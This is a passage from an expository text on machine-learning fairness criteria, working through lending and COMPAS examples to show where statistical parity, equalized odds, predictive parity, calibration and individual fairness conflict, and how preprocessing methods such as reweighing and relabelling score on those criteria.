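They prove that, under such conditions, giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice. Some fairer policy is at least as good for both sides, and strictly better for one, after each policy has changed its own population. This holds for a fairness rule that never lowers any group's approval rate. If the rule can also reduce lending to the advantaged group, the result holds only if the lender's gain in one group outweighs its loss in the other. The credit score data gave the same result when the lender's loss depended only on the loans it made.

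The result changes if the lender aims for accuracy and so counts rejected repayers as mistakes. Its record can then improve because defaults have made some borrowers' prospects worse and therefore easier to predict. Harm to the group can also look like improvement under a variant of equality of opportunity. If rejection damages people's finances more than a default would, a lender may reduce the number of repayers it rejects by rejecting more people, because some of them will become unable to repay and no longer count as repayers.

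### Missing or unreliable group data

A bank without group data can't compare error rates between groups or adjust its decisions by group. If it guesses people's groups, for example from surnames, the effect of wrong guesses depends on whether they are related to its decisions.

Suppose each group contains 100 repayers, and the true positive rates are 0.9 in group A = 1 and 0.7 in group A = 0. If the records assign a random 20 percent of each group to the other, the measured rates are 0.86 and 0.74. To equalize them, the bank cancels 14 percent of its approvals in group A = 1 instead of the necessary 22 percent. If it knows applicants' true groups when it does this, the actual gap falls from 0.20 to about 0.07. Awasthi and colleagues found the same pattern for equalized odds. Random errors in the group records make the classifier look fairer than it is, so post-processing changes it less.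 In most of their experiments, the adjusted classifier was also no less accurate than one adjusted using correct group data.

Now suppose the bank guesses each applicant's group from their postcode, which its classifier also uses. Of the 30 repayers it rejects in group A = 0, 20 live in areas where most people belong to group A = 1, so the bank records them as members of that group. The measured true positive rates are then 90/120, or 0.75, for group A = 1 and 70/80, or 0.875, for group A = 0, so the disadvantaged group appears to be ahead. If the bank equalizes the measured rates by cancelling approvals in group A = 0, that group's actual true positive rate falls to 0.6 and the actual gap grows from 0.20 to 0.30.

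Awasthi and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case because the errors are related to the classifier's decisions. They think a bank could plausibly avoid such errors by guessing race from surnames and creditworthiness from income. But without reliable group data, the bank will find it hard to verify whether it has avoided them.

### What causal criteria add

A criterion can distinguish Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios only if it depends on why group membership and the score are related. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group. It does not use the recorded outcome, so biased ratings do not enter the criterion directly.

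A counterfactual test changes a person's gender and also whatever would have been different as a result. Castelnovo and colleagues give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where women tended to apply to more demanding departments. A man might have applied to a different department had he been a woman, so the test has to change his department as well as his gender. A classifier that ignores gender automatically passes a test that changes only the gender entry in someone's file, but it can fail the counterfactual test.

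Both of the original scores in Hardt and colleagues' scenarios fail the strict form of the criterion, because belonging to the other group would also change a person's income in one scenario and their chance of repaying in the other. A path-specific version lets the analyst declare some influences legitimate. Someone who considers income a fair basis for lending could then accept the income score and still reject the one that uses the language spoken at home, a distinction that no oblivious test can make.

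The analyst has to supply a causal model showing which features group membership affects, and how. Castelnovo and colleagues say that building one mostly takes a mixture of domain knowledge and statistical inference. Hardt and colleagues wanted to avoid such assumptions, but in their example two opposite causal models fit the same data, so data alone cannot replace them. Causal feature selection, which uses such a model to choose a classifier's inputs, depends on the same assumptions.

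Liu and colleagues argue that their approach requires less modelling, because it covers only how a decision affects a person's later score and not how race or gender shapes everything else about them. But while the approach can predict whether a loan will help someone, it cannot determine whether the bank had a fair reason to refuse the loan.

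## Where the three criteria conflict

Whether a bank can satisfy all three criteria at once depends mostly on the groups' base rates of repayment. The bank would have to treat similar applicants alike, approve both groups at nearly the same rate and give repayers in both groups the same chance of a loan. If the groups repay at different rates, some pairs of criteria cannot both be met by any classifier that does better than a lottery, and other pairs can be met together only with a tradeoff.

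### Equal selection rates and equalized odds

Everyone a bank approves either repays or defaults. If p is a group's base rate, its selection rate is therefore

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's then gives

gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

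The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, defaulters are as likely to get a loan as repayers, so the classifier is no better than chance at telling them apart.

Suppose 50 percent of applicants in group A = 1 and 30 percent in group A = 0 would repay a loan. The bank approves 80 percent of repayers and 10 percent of defaulters in each group, so its classifier satisfies equalized odds. The selection rates are 0.45 and 0.31, and their ratio of 0.69 is below the 0.8 required by the 80 percent rule.

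The 80 percent rule allows some difference between the groups' approval rates, so a classifier can sometimes satisfy both it and equalized odds. A perfect predictor's disparate impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates, which is 0.6 here, and approving some defaulters in both groups moves it closer to 1. The ratio reaches 0.8 when the false positive rate is a third of the true positive rate. To pass, the bank would have to approve at least 27 percent of defaulters instead of 10 percent, which would make its decisions less accurate. If the disadvantaged group's base rate is at least four fifths of the other group's, every classifier that satisfies equalized odds and does better than chance also passes the rule. The German credit data narrowly miss this condition, with a ratio of 0.79 between the age groups' base rates. In the Adult data, the ratio of women's base rate to men's is 0.35.

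Equal opportunity is easier to reconcile with the 80 percent rule because it does not constrain the false positive rates. The bank can keep the true positive rate at 0.8 in both groups and approve more defaulters in group A = 0 to raise that group's approval rate.

| False positive rate in A = 0 | Selection rate in A = 0 | Disparate impact ratio | Share of approved applicants in A = 0 who repay |
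|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 77% |
| 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 67% |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 53% |

In group A = 1, 89 percent of approved applicants repay. Even if the bank rejected all of that group's defaulters, the group's selection rate would be 0.40 and the ratio 0.78, which is still too low to pass the rule. To pass while keeping the true positive rate at 0.8, the bank has to approve more defaulters in group A = 0, which may damage their credit.

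Researchers already knew that statistical parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) add a graph of the conflict and discuss what it means for Dutch practice. They plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate. For a fixed selection rate q, the possible points for a group with base rate p lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/p. Lines for groups with different base rates cross only where the true and false positive rates both equal q, which is on the diagonal that represents random selection.

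In the example, a bank preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young workers. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young workers repay on time. The line for experienced workers has a slope of −2, and the line for young workers has a slope of −9. Each cell gives the rate for experienced workers, then for young workers.

| Bank's choice | True positive rates | False positive rates | Selection rates |
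|---|---|---|---|
| Select at random | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Equalized odds | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.34 |
| Parity and equal true positive rates | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.26 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Parity and equal false positive rates | 0.45, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Only random selection satisfies both criteria, and it turns away 70 percent of the people who would repay.

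The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for organisations that use profiling to decide whom to investigate. It requires them to compare each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this comparison is equivalent to statistical parity. The framework doesn't explicitly mention error rates, so an organisation could pass while wrongly selecting people from one group more often. An organisation could also fail only because base rates differ between groups. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking the base rates before drawing conclusions. This is good advice but hard to follow. Organisations often rely on statistical parity because they have no reliable outcome data, which they would also need to calculate base rates.

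### The COMPAS dispute

A different conflict became public through COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which covers defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more as higher risk and checked who reoffended within two years.

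| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher risk. Northpointe replied that the label meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten people who received it in each group reoffended. If a low-risk label is the favourable decision, the true positive rates are 0.55 for Black defendants and 0.77 for white defendants, so COMPAS fails equal opportunity. It also gives that label to 41 percent of Black defendants and 65 percent of white defendants, a ratio of 0.63.

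Northpointe's criterion is called predictive parity. It requires equal precision, which for a bank is the share of approved applicants who repay. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how precision limits the error rates. If v is the precision,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × TPR

The formula follows from counting approvals. In a group of 100 people, the bank approves 100 × p × TPR repayers and, for each of them, (1 − v)/v defaulters. Dividing the number of approved defaulters by the number of defaulters in the group, 100 × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate.

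The bank in the first example satisfies predictive parity, because 80 percent of approved applicants repay in both groups. In group A = 1, the base rate is 0.68, so the formula gives a false positive rate of 2.125 × 0.25 × 0.94, or 0.50. In group A = 0, the base rate is 0.50, so the rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 0.20. Both match the original table. If a bank approves some repayers, and the groups have different base rates but equal precision and equal true positive rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the bank approves no defaulters.

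Chouldechova treats reoffending as the positive outcome, and the same formula applies. Suppose that, in both groups, 61 percent of defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended and 63 percent of reoffenders had been labeled higher-risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 43 percent of Black defendants and 26 percent of white defendants would still be labeled higher-risk, so most of the gap that ProPublica found would remain. Raising the cutoff doesn't solve the problem either. Chouldechova found that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity when the label covered scores above 4, and at every higher cutoff, but its error rates were unequal at all of these cutoffs.

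This explains the gap, but the gap can still cause harm. Suppose courts gave everyone labelled low risk the minimum sentence and everyone labelled higher risk the maximum, which was 12 months longer. By Chouldechova's calculation, the average difference in sentence equals 12 months times the difference in error rates. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants.

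*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its data set had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it affects precision, and a higher-risk label was probably right less often than the table suggests.

### Calibrated scores

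Calibration within groups applies at each score, while predictive parity applies to everyone above a cutoff taken together. A calibrated score can therefore fail predictive parity. Suppose everyone a bank approves scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and these scores are accurate chances of repayment. If half of the approved applicants in one group score 0.9, 75 percent of them repay. If only a fifth of the approved applicants in the other group score 0.9, 66 percent repay.

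Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked when a score can satisfy three conditions:

- Of the people in either group who score 0.8, 80 percent repay, and likewise for every other score. This is a strong form of calibration, since the score has to equal the actual chance of repayment.
- Repayers have the same average score in both groups.
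- Defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. The first bank's score is calibrated but not perfect. Repayers average 0.76 in group A = 1 and 0.68 in group A = 0, and defaulters average 0.50 and 0.32.

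The proof holds for any method of producing scores, including a human expert's probability estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example in which more women than men carry a disease. Any imperfect test must do at least one of three things: give estimates that are too high or too low for at least one sex, give male and female carriers different average estimates, or give healthy men and healthy women different average estimates.

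A bank can still use a calibrated score to make decisions that satisfy equalized odds, by setting a separate cutoff for each group and randomizing some decisions. The conflict then reappears in the decisions, because approved applicants in the two groups can repay at different rates. If the base rate of repayment is 0.5 in group A = 1 and 0.3 in group A = 0, and both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, then 89 percent of approved applicants in group A = 1 repay, compared with 77 percent in group A = 0. A lender that noticed this would have a financial reason to charge group A = 0 more interest.

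*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold if the false positive rates differ. With the same base rates as before, and a true positive rate of 0.8 and a precision of 0.8 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 0.20 in group A = 1 and 0.09 in group A = 0. The classifier would have to distinguish repayers from defaulters better in the disadvantaged group. If the data on that group are worse, the bank may have to make its predictions for the other group less accurate to satisfy both criteria.

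Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, their average scores are equal, but calibration requires each group's average to equal its base rate. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes this result and extends it to equal precision for a single label, but the extension does not always hold. For example, if the base rates are 0.5 in group A = 1 and 0.3 in group A = 0, a bank could approve 30 percent of each group and have 80 percent of approved applicants repay in both. The true positive rates would be 0.48 in group A = 1 and 0.80 in group A = 0.

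### How much an approximate version allows

Nobody needs exact equality, so it matters how quickly these conflicts fade as the conditions are relaxed. Kleinberg and colleagues allow each of their three conditions to be off by a proportion ε. They prove that either the base rates must then be within f(ε) of each other or repayers in each group must have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

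f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + ¾)

With a tolerance of 1 percent, f is about 0.11, so the base rates must be within 11 percentage points of each other, or repayers must score at least 0.89 on average. With a tolerance of 5 percent, these limits become 32 points and 0.68, which many real data sets would meet. The theorem is therefore much less restrictive for a regulator who tolerates moderate differences.

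The exact equation gives a better idea of how much the conflict is likely to matter. If repayers average 0.70 in both groups and the base rates are 0.50 and 0.48, defaulters average 0.30 and 0.28, a difference few people would object to. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.30, defaulters average 0.30 and 0.13. The conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds also shrinks as the base rates get closer, because under equalized odds the gap in selection rates is proportional to the gap in base rates.

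Even when base rates are equal, the most accurate score may fail the second or third of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. Giving everyone the same score satisfies all three, but that score is useless. If people with the same features must receive the same score, determining whether any informative score satisfies all three conditions is computationally intractable in general.

### The same score and different decisions

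The Lipschitz condition also conflicts with group criteria when meeting them requires different cutoffs for different groups. Suppose a bank equalizes true positive rates with a cutoff of 0.6 for group A = 1 and 0.5 for group A = 0. Two applicants, one from each group, both have a 0.55 chance of repaying. The bank rejects the one from group A = 1 and approves the other. If the similarity metric is the difference in chances of repaying, the applicants are at distance 0 but their chances of approval differ by 1, the largest violation possible.

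If the similarity metric in fairness through awareness depends only on a person's score, people with the same score must have the same chance of a loan. The bank therefore cannot set a different cutoff for each group. Randomizing decisions near each cutoff makes the change in loan chances less abrupt, but people with the same score can still have different chances depending on their group.

Hiding the group from the classifier does not restore equal treatment either. Menon and Williamson prove that, for common measures of accuracy and fairness, the best classifier under statistical parity or equal opportunity compares each person's chance of repaying with a cutoff that varies from person to person. When the bank doesn't know people's groups, each person's cutoff depends on the probability that they belong to each group, given their features. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying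 can then get different decisions because one resembles members of group A = 0. For the same reason, the group-blind hiring method described earlier favoured applicants with long hair.

The conflict between the Lipschitz condition and the 80 percent rule disappears when the groups are close together under the metric. Dwork and colleagues proved that if a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the gap in selection rates is at most the earthmover distance between the groups. Such a classifier therefore passes the 80 percent rule if the share of group A = 1 it selects is at least five times that distance. If the distance is 0.05, selecting 25 percent of that group is enough. The first bank, where high and low scorers are 0.6 apart and the earthmover distance is 0.18, would have to select 90 percent to be sure of passing.

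By the same argument, the gap in true positive rates cannot exceed the earthmover distance between the two groups' repayers, which is 0.085 at the first bank. Similar treatment therefore also gives equal opportunity when repayers look alike in both groups, even if one group contains many more of them. If repayers in group A = 0 tend to have worse scores, the bank may have to choose between the two criteria.

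### Trusting the features or assuming equal groups

One can show mathematically where the criteria conflict, but not which one to give up. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) argues that the choice depends on what one believes about the measurements. All three had co-written the disparate impact paper with Feldman.

"On the (Im)possibility of Fairness" distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker wants to judge, called the construct space, from the features it can record, called the observed space. For example, a college may want students with grit but have only their scores on a survey about grit. Since nobody can observe the construct space, any guarantee about it needs an assumption.

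Under one possible assumption, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", the recorded features closely reflect people's true qualities. A rule that treats people with similar records alike then treats people with similar true qualities alike. Under the competing assumption, "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities. Any large difference between the groups' records must then come from biased measurement, and equalizing the groups' results corrects for it.

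Using a criterion under the wrong assumption causes harm. Suppose a test understates the ability of everyone in group A = 0 by 100 points. A college that trusts the scores will treat an applicant who should have scored 1400 like one who should have scored 1300. If the test is instead accurate and the groups really differ, a college that equalizes selection rates will reject some applicants in group A = 1 who are stronger than applicants it accepts from group A = 0.

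Friedler and colleagues place Dwork and colleagues' similarity condition under the first assumption, since it needs a metric that reflects true similarity. They place the 80 percent rule and data repair under the second. When the earthmover distance between the groups is small, both assumptions can hold, and the criteria agree. Equalized odds, which they do not discuss, doesn't fit neatly under either assumption, because it relies on the recorded outcomes but does not assume that the features predict them equally well in both groups.

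"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. Someone may accept that applicants from better schools are better prepared, but think a college should ignore the difference because applicants did not choose their schools. Evidence about test accuracy could not refute that view.

This account makes hidden assumptions visible, but one of its weaknesses is that it doesn't settle what to do when a recorded gap is partly real. If a biased test causes 60 points of a 100-point gap, trusting the scores leaves those 60 points uncorrected, and treating the groups as equal overcorrects by 40. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that bias can add to a real difference, but neither of their guarantees covers that case.

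*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the definitions of structural bias and non-discrimination both compare something observable with the unknowable construct space. An auditor therefore cannot measure either one without first assuming the answer.

Group criteria give a weak guarantee even if the groups really are equal, as the guarantee assumes. They constrain how decisions are distributed in each group but not which members receive them, so a bank could carry out the self-fulfilling prophecy described earlier and still count as non-discriminatory. Friedler and colleagues answer a similar objection about job interviews by saying that the discrimination would show up in the final hiring decisions. That answer doesn't work for loans, because approving the loan is the final decision.

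A compromise between the criteria still depends on how accurate the data are. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) presents FAIM, a method for trading off mutually exclusive criteria, and explains its limits in Friedler and colleagues' terms. FAIM works on the observed data. It can correct biased features if the recorded outcomes are close to the truth, but not if the outcomes are also biased.

### Is the conflict only apparent?

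Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle, because criteria of either type can express either view of why groups differ.

| Why the groups differ | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity metric based on unadjusted features | Calibration within groups |
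| Unjust social structures | Similarity metric adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

Suppose a bank's records show that men have repaid more reliably than women, but the bank finds that its clerks gave men more time to pay. It could correct the women's records before measuring similarity, or it could adjust the data to bring the groups' approval rates together. Either way, a man might lose a loan to a woman whose original record was worse than his. He and the bank would disagree about whether the records were fair, and switching from a group criterion to an individual one would not resolve that disagreement.

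Binns also argues that individual fairness does not treat people as individuals in any deep sense, because a classifier still bases its prediction about an applicant on the outcomes of earlier people with the same features. Considering each case on its own merits would mean looking at circumstances that the features leave out. He suggests that anyone who thinks fairness requires this should reconsider using machine learning for the decision at all.

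This is a convincing account of many disputes, including the earlier one over SAT scores. But the criteria can still conflict when people agree about the cause of a disparity. Suppose a college believes that injustice explains 100 points of a 150-point gap. The adjusted metric leaves a 50-point difference, which can lead to unequal selection rates, while statistical parity requires equal rates. Even if injustice explains the entire gap, statistical parity would let the college pick the weakest applicants from group A = 0, which the adjusted metric would not.

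Binns's claim that equal false positive rates reflect a belief in structural bias is also doubtful. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds no matter how much the base rates differ, so using the criterion means accepting the recorded outcomes even if injustice produced them. Someone who thinks that police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour has little reason to trust error rates calculated from arrests.

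Binns concedes that institutions will find it hard to agree on how much of a disparity is unjust, and that people may question the institutions' right to decide. He also notes that his two explanations are not the only ones. For example, the disadvantaged group might turn out to be better qualified once all bias is removed.

### Which pairs can hold together

The table assumes that group A = 0 has the lower base rate. Its results apply to classifiers that do better than a lottery, because a lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies statistical parity, equalized odds and the Lipschitz condition.

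| Pair of criteria | Compatible? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity and the 80 percent rule | Yes | Equal selection rates have a ratio of 1 |
| Equalized odds and equal opportunity | Yes | Equalized odds includes equal opportunity |
| Statistical parity and equal opportunity | Under a condition | The false positive rate is higher in group A = 0 |
| 80 percent rule and equal opportunity | Under a condition | The false positive rate in group A = 0 is high enough to bring the ratio to 0.8 |
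| Statistical parity and equalized odds | No | The gap in selection rates is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates |
| 80 percent rule and equalized odds | Under a condition | The base rates have a ratio of at least 0.8, or the shared false positive rate is high enough |
| Predictive parity and equal opportunity | Under a condition | The false positive rates differ, unless no approved applicant defaults |
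| Predictive parity and equalized odds | Under a condition | No approved applicant defaults |
| Predictive parity and statistical parity | Under a condition | The true positive rate is higher in group A = 0 |
| Calibrated scores and equal score distributions | No | Each group's average score equals its base rate |
| Calibrated scores and equal average scores for repayers and for defaulters | Under a condition | Prediction is perfect |
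| Lipschitz condition and approximate statistical parity | Under a condition | Guaranteed if the earthmover distance between the groups is close to 0 |
| Lipschitz condition and the 80 percent rule | Under a condition | Guaranteed if the selection rate in group A = 1 is at least five times the earthmover distance |
| Lipschitz condition and approximate equal opportunity | Under a condition | Guaranteed if the two groups' repayers are close together under the metric |
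| Lipschitz condition on scores and different cutoffs for each group | No | People with the same score receive different decisions |

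## How preprocessing methods score on the criteria

Preprocessing methods, such as Feldman and colleagues' repair, change the training data before a classifier is fitted to it. Researchers compare these methods by running them on the same data sets and calculating a few metrics, which are cruder versions of the three criteria. When base rates differ between groups, no useful method can score perfectly on all of these metrics, so a method's rank depends partly on the metric used.

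### Turning the criteria into numbers

Most of the measures subtract the rate for group A = 1 from the rate for the disadvantaged group, A = 0, so a negative number means the disadvantaged group has the lower rate. *Fair Preprocessing* (Biswas and Rajan, 2021) gives the usual formulas. The table applies them to the first bank, which approves 50 percent of group A = 0 and 80 percent of group A = 1.

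| Measure | Calculation for the first bank | Result | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.50/0.80 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Statistical parity difference | 0.50 − 0.80 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.80 − 0.94 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | Average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, −0.14 and −0.30 | −0.22 | 0 |

A benchmark that reports the disparate impact ratio doesn't account for the employer's chance to show that its requirement is related to the job. Feldman and colleagues also wanted to certify a data set for every possible classifier, but a benchmark calculates the ratio for one classifier on one test file. The statistical parity difference subtracts one of the same two selection rates from the other, which can make a large relative difference look small. For example, rates of 2 and 10 percent are only 8 points apart, although one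 is five times the other.

The equal opportunity difference measures the gap between groups' true positive rates, not how high the rates are, so a bank that rejects every applicant gets a perfect score of 0. Like equality of opportunity, it also depends on recorded outcomes that may be wrong.

The average odds difference is the least faithful of the four. Equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero, but a positive gap can cancel a negative one in an average. In an earlier example, the false and true positive rates were 0.2 and 0.9 in group A = 1, and 0.3 and 0.7 in group A = 0. The gaps are +0.1 and −0.2, so the average odds difference is only −0.05, even though the classifier is much worse at telling repayers from defaulters in group A = 0, which equalized odds should penalise. Biswas and Rajan also use an error rate difference, which adds the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.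 This difference is 0.3 here, but it is zero when one group's true and false positive rates are both lower by the same amount.

Benchmarks also use different scales. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) divides each group's rate by the overall rate and reports the largest deviation from 1. At the first bank, this deviation is 0.23 for selection rates and 0.09 for true positive rates.

### Nearest neighbours in place of a similarity metric

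Nobody can test the Lipschitz condition on the standard data sets, because they come without a similarity metric. The usual substitute is the consistency score from Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. Three of the paper's authors, Zemel, Pitassi and Dwork, had also worked on "Fairness through awareness". The score compares each person's decision with the average decision among the k people whose features are closest:

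consistency = 1 − average of |Ŷ − mean Ŷ of the k nearest neighbours|

A score of 1 means that everyone gets the same decision as their neighbours. (The formula as printed subtracts the sum of the neighbours' decisions. With five neighbours, a bank that approves everyone would then score 0.2, so the authors must have intended the mean.)

The score uses plain distance between recorded features instead of a public judgment about which differences matter. The analyst's scaling of the columns then determines how much an extra dependant counts compared with an extra thousand dollars of income. The score also does not correct a biased feature, whereas the metric that added 150 points to some SAT scores did.

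The Lipschitz condition applies to every pair of people, but the consistency score compares each person only with their neighbours and then averages the results. If 1,000 applicants are evenly spaced by credit score and a bank approves the top 500, the decisions badly violate the Lipschitz condition at the cutoff. But if each applicant has four neighbours, only the four people closest to the cutoff have a neighbour with a different decision, so the consistency score is 0.9985.

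A classifier can also score high while discriminating blatantly. If the features separate the two groups well, almost all of a person's neighbours belong to the same group as that person. A bank that approves everyone in group A = 1 and rejects everyone in group A = 0 then scores close to 1. The consistency score is therefore least useful for measuring fairness in data like Adult, where the other features predict gender very well.

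### Relabelling and reweighing

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes two simple methods that aim at statistical parity. Suppose a bank's training data contain 50 people in group A = 1 and 50 in group A = 0, and the recorded outcome is positive for 30 people in the first group and 15 in the second. The base rates are then 60 and 30 percent.

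Relabelling, which they call massaging, changes some of the recorded outcomes:

1. Fit an ordinary classifier to the data and use it to score everyone.
2. List the members of group A = 0 with negative outcomes, starting with the highest score, and the members of group A = 1 with positive outcomes, starting with the lowest.
3. Reverse the outcomes of the first M people on each list, where M is the gap in base rates times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the total number of people.

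Here M is 0.30 × 50 × 50/100, or 7.5, which the method rounds up to 8. Group A = 1 then has 22 positive outcomes and group A = 0 has 23. Kamiran and Calders pick borderline people because changing their labels should reduce accuracy least.

If prejudiced managers produced the outcomes, relabelling may correct some of their mistakes, but if the outcomes are accurate repayment records, it makes 16 of the 100 labels false. Kamiran and Calders prove that a loss of accuracy of this size is unavoidable when the labels are right. Starting from a perfect classifier and keeping the total number of approvals fixed, narrowing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by 2 × (share of group A = 0) × (share of group A = 1) points. With groups of equal size, that is half a point, so closing a 30-point gap lowers accuracy by 15 points.

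Reweighing changes how much each person counts in training without changing the labels. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the number of people expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Of the 100 people, 50 are in group A = 1 and 45 have a positive outcome, so the expected number with both is 50 × 45/100, or 22.5.

| Group and outcome | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
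|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, positive | 30 | 22.5 | 0.75 |
| A = 1, negative | 20 | 27.5 | 1.375 |
| A = 0, positive | 15 | 22.5 | 1.5 |
| A = 0, negative | 35 | 27.5 | 0.79 |

After weighting, 45 percent of each group has a positive outcome. Some learning algorithms can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also offer a version that duplicates some people's records and deletes others. The "preferential" form of this version picks records near the borderline, where Kamiran and Calders think past discrimination is most likely to have affected the outcome.

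Balanced training data don't guarantee balanced decisions, and Kamiran and Calders say only that less discriminatory predictions are "likely" to follow. Suppose the bank's classifier uses only one feature, whether someone owns a home.

| | Positive outcomes: homeowners | Negative outcomes: homeowners | All homeowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A = 1 | 27 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 37 of 50 |
| Group A = 0 | 9 of 15 | 7 of 35 | 16 of 50 |

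In the original data, 68 percent of homeowners and 19 percent of other people have a positive outcome. With the weights, these figures become 64 and 24 percent. In both cases, a bank with a cutoff of one half approves the homeowners and rejects everyone else, so reweighing changes no decisions. The bank still approves 74 percent of group A = 1 and 32 percent of group A = 0. The weights remove the link between group and outcome in the training data, but they leave the link between group and features, and the classifier uses the features to make decisions. Feldman and colleagues' repair removes the link between group and features but leaves the link between group and outcome in the training data.

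In practice the methods often narrow the gap in selection rates. On the Adult data, a decision tree selected men about 16.5 percentage points more often than women, and removing sex from the features barely changed this. Preferential sampling cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1 to 84.3 percent. Relabelling and preferential sampling generally gave the best combinations of accuracy and parity, with reweighing somewhat behind. Kamiran and Calders tested the classifiers on unaltered records, so the accuracy figures measure how well they predict the original, possibly biased, labels.

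### Learned representations and optimized preprocessing

Zemel and colleagues replace each person's features with a new description that should no longer reveal the person's group. Their method, learned fair representations, chooses a set of prototypes, which are points in the feature space that act as typical people. Each person belongs to every prototype with some probability, which is higher for closer prototypes. Each prototype has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted chance of a positive outcome is the average of these scores, weighted by the person's probabilities. Training moves the prototypes and adjusts their scores to minimise

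L = a × L_group + b × L_features + c × L_outcome

The first term is the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to a prototype, summed over all prototypes. The second measures the information lost about the original features, and the third measures the error in predicting the recorded outcome. The designer sets a, b and c to weight the three terms.

Following Dwork and colleagues, the scheme has an impartial party build the representation, and a vendor who wants to classify people sees only that. It fills two gaps in their framework by mapping people who were not in the training data and by learning, separately for each group, how much each feature should count towards distance. But the method chooses these distances to meet the three goals in the formula, and nobody has judged whether they are fair.

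If L_group is zero, the two groups have the same average predicted chance of a positive outcome, but their selection rates can still differ widely once the vendor applies a cutoff. Suppose 80 percent of group A = 1 have a predicted chance of 0.6 and the rest 0.1, while 20 percent of group A = 0 have 0.9 and the rest 0.4. Both groups average 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.5 selects 80 percent of group A = 1 and 20 percent of group A = 0.

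Calmon, Wei and Ramamurthy (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, change records at random, using optimisation to choose the probabilities. The optimisation balances how strongly outcomes still depend on the protected attribute, how closely the new data resemble the old, and how far any individual's record moves. Relabelling and reweighing do not include the third consideration. With it, a bank can, for instance, allow a change that moves someone up one income band but forbid one that turns a long history of defaults into a clean record. This resembles individual fairness, since someone has to decide which changes to a person are small. But it limits the distance between a person's old and new records, whereas the Lipschitz condition limits the difference in treatment between two people.

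### Results that depend on the data split

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) was the first broad comparison to include the repair. The researchers ran the repair and three other fairness methods on the firefighter, Adult and German credit data and on two versions of COMPAS. They trained each method on a random two thirds of the records and tested it on the rest, repeating this for ten random splits. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every data set. A single method's scores also varied a great deal from one split to the next, which earlier papers had not reported.

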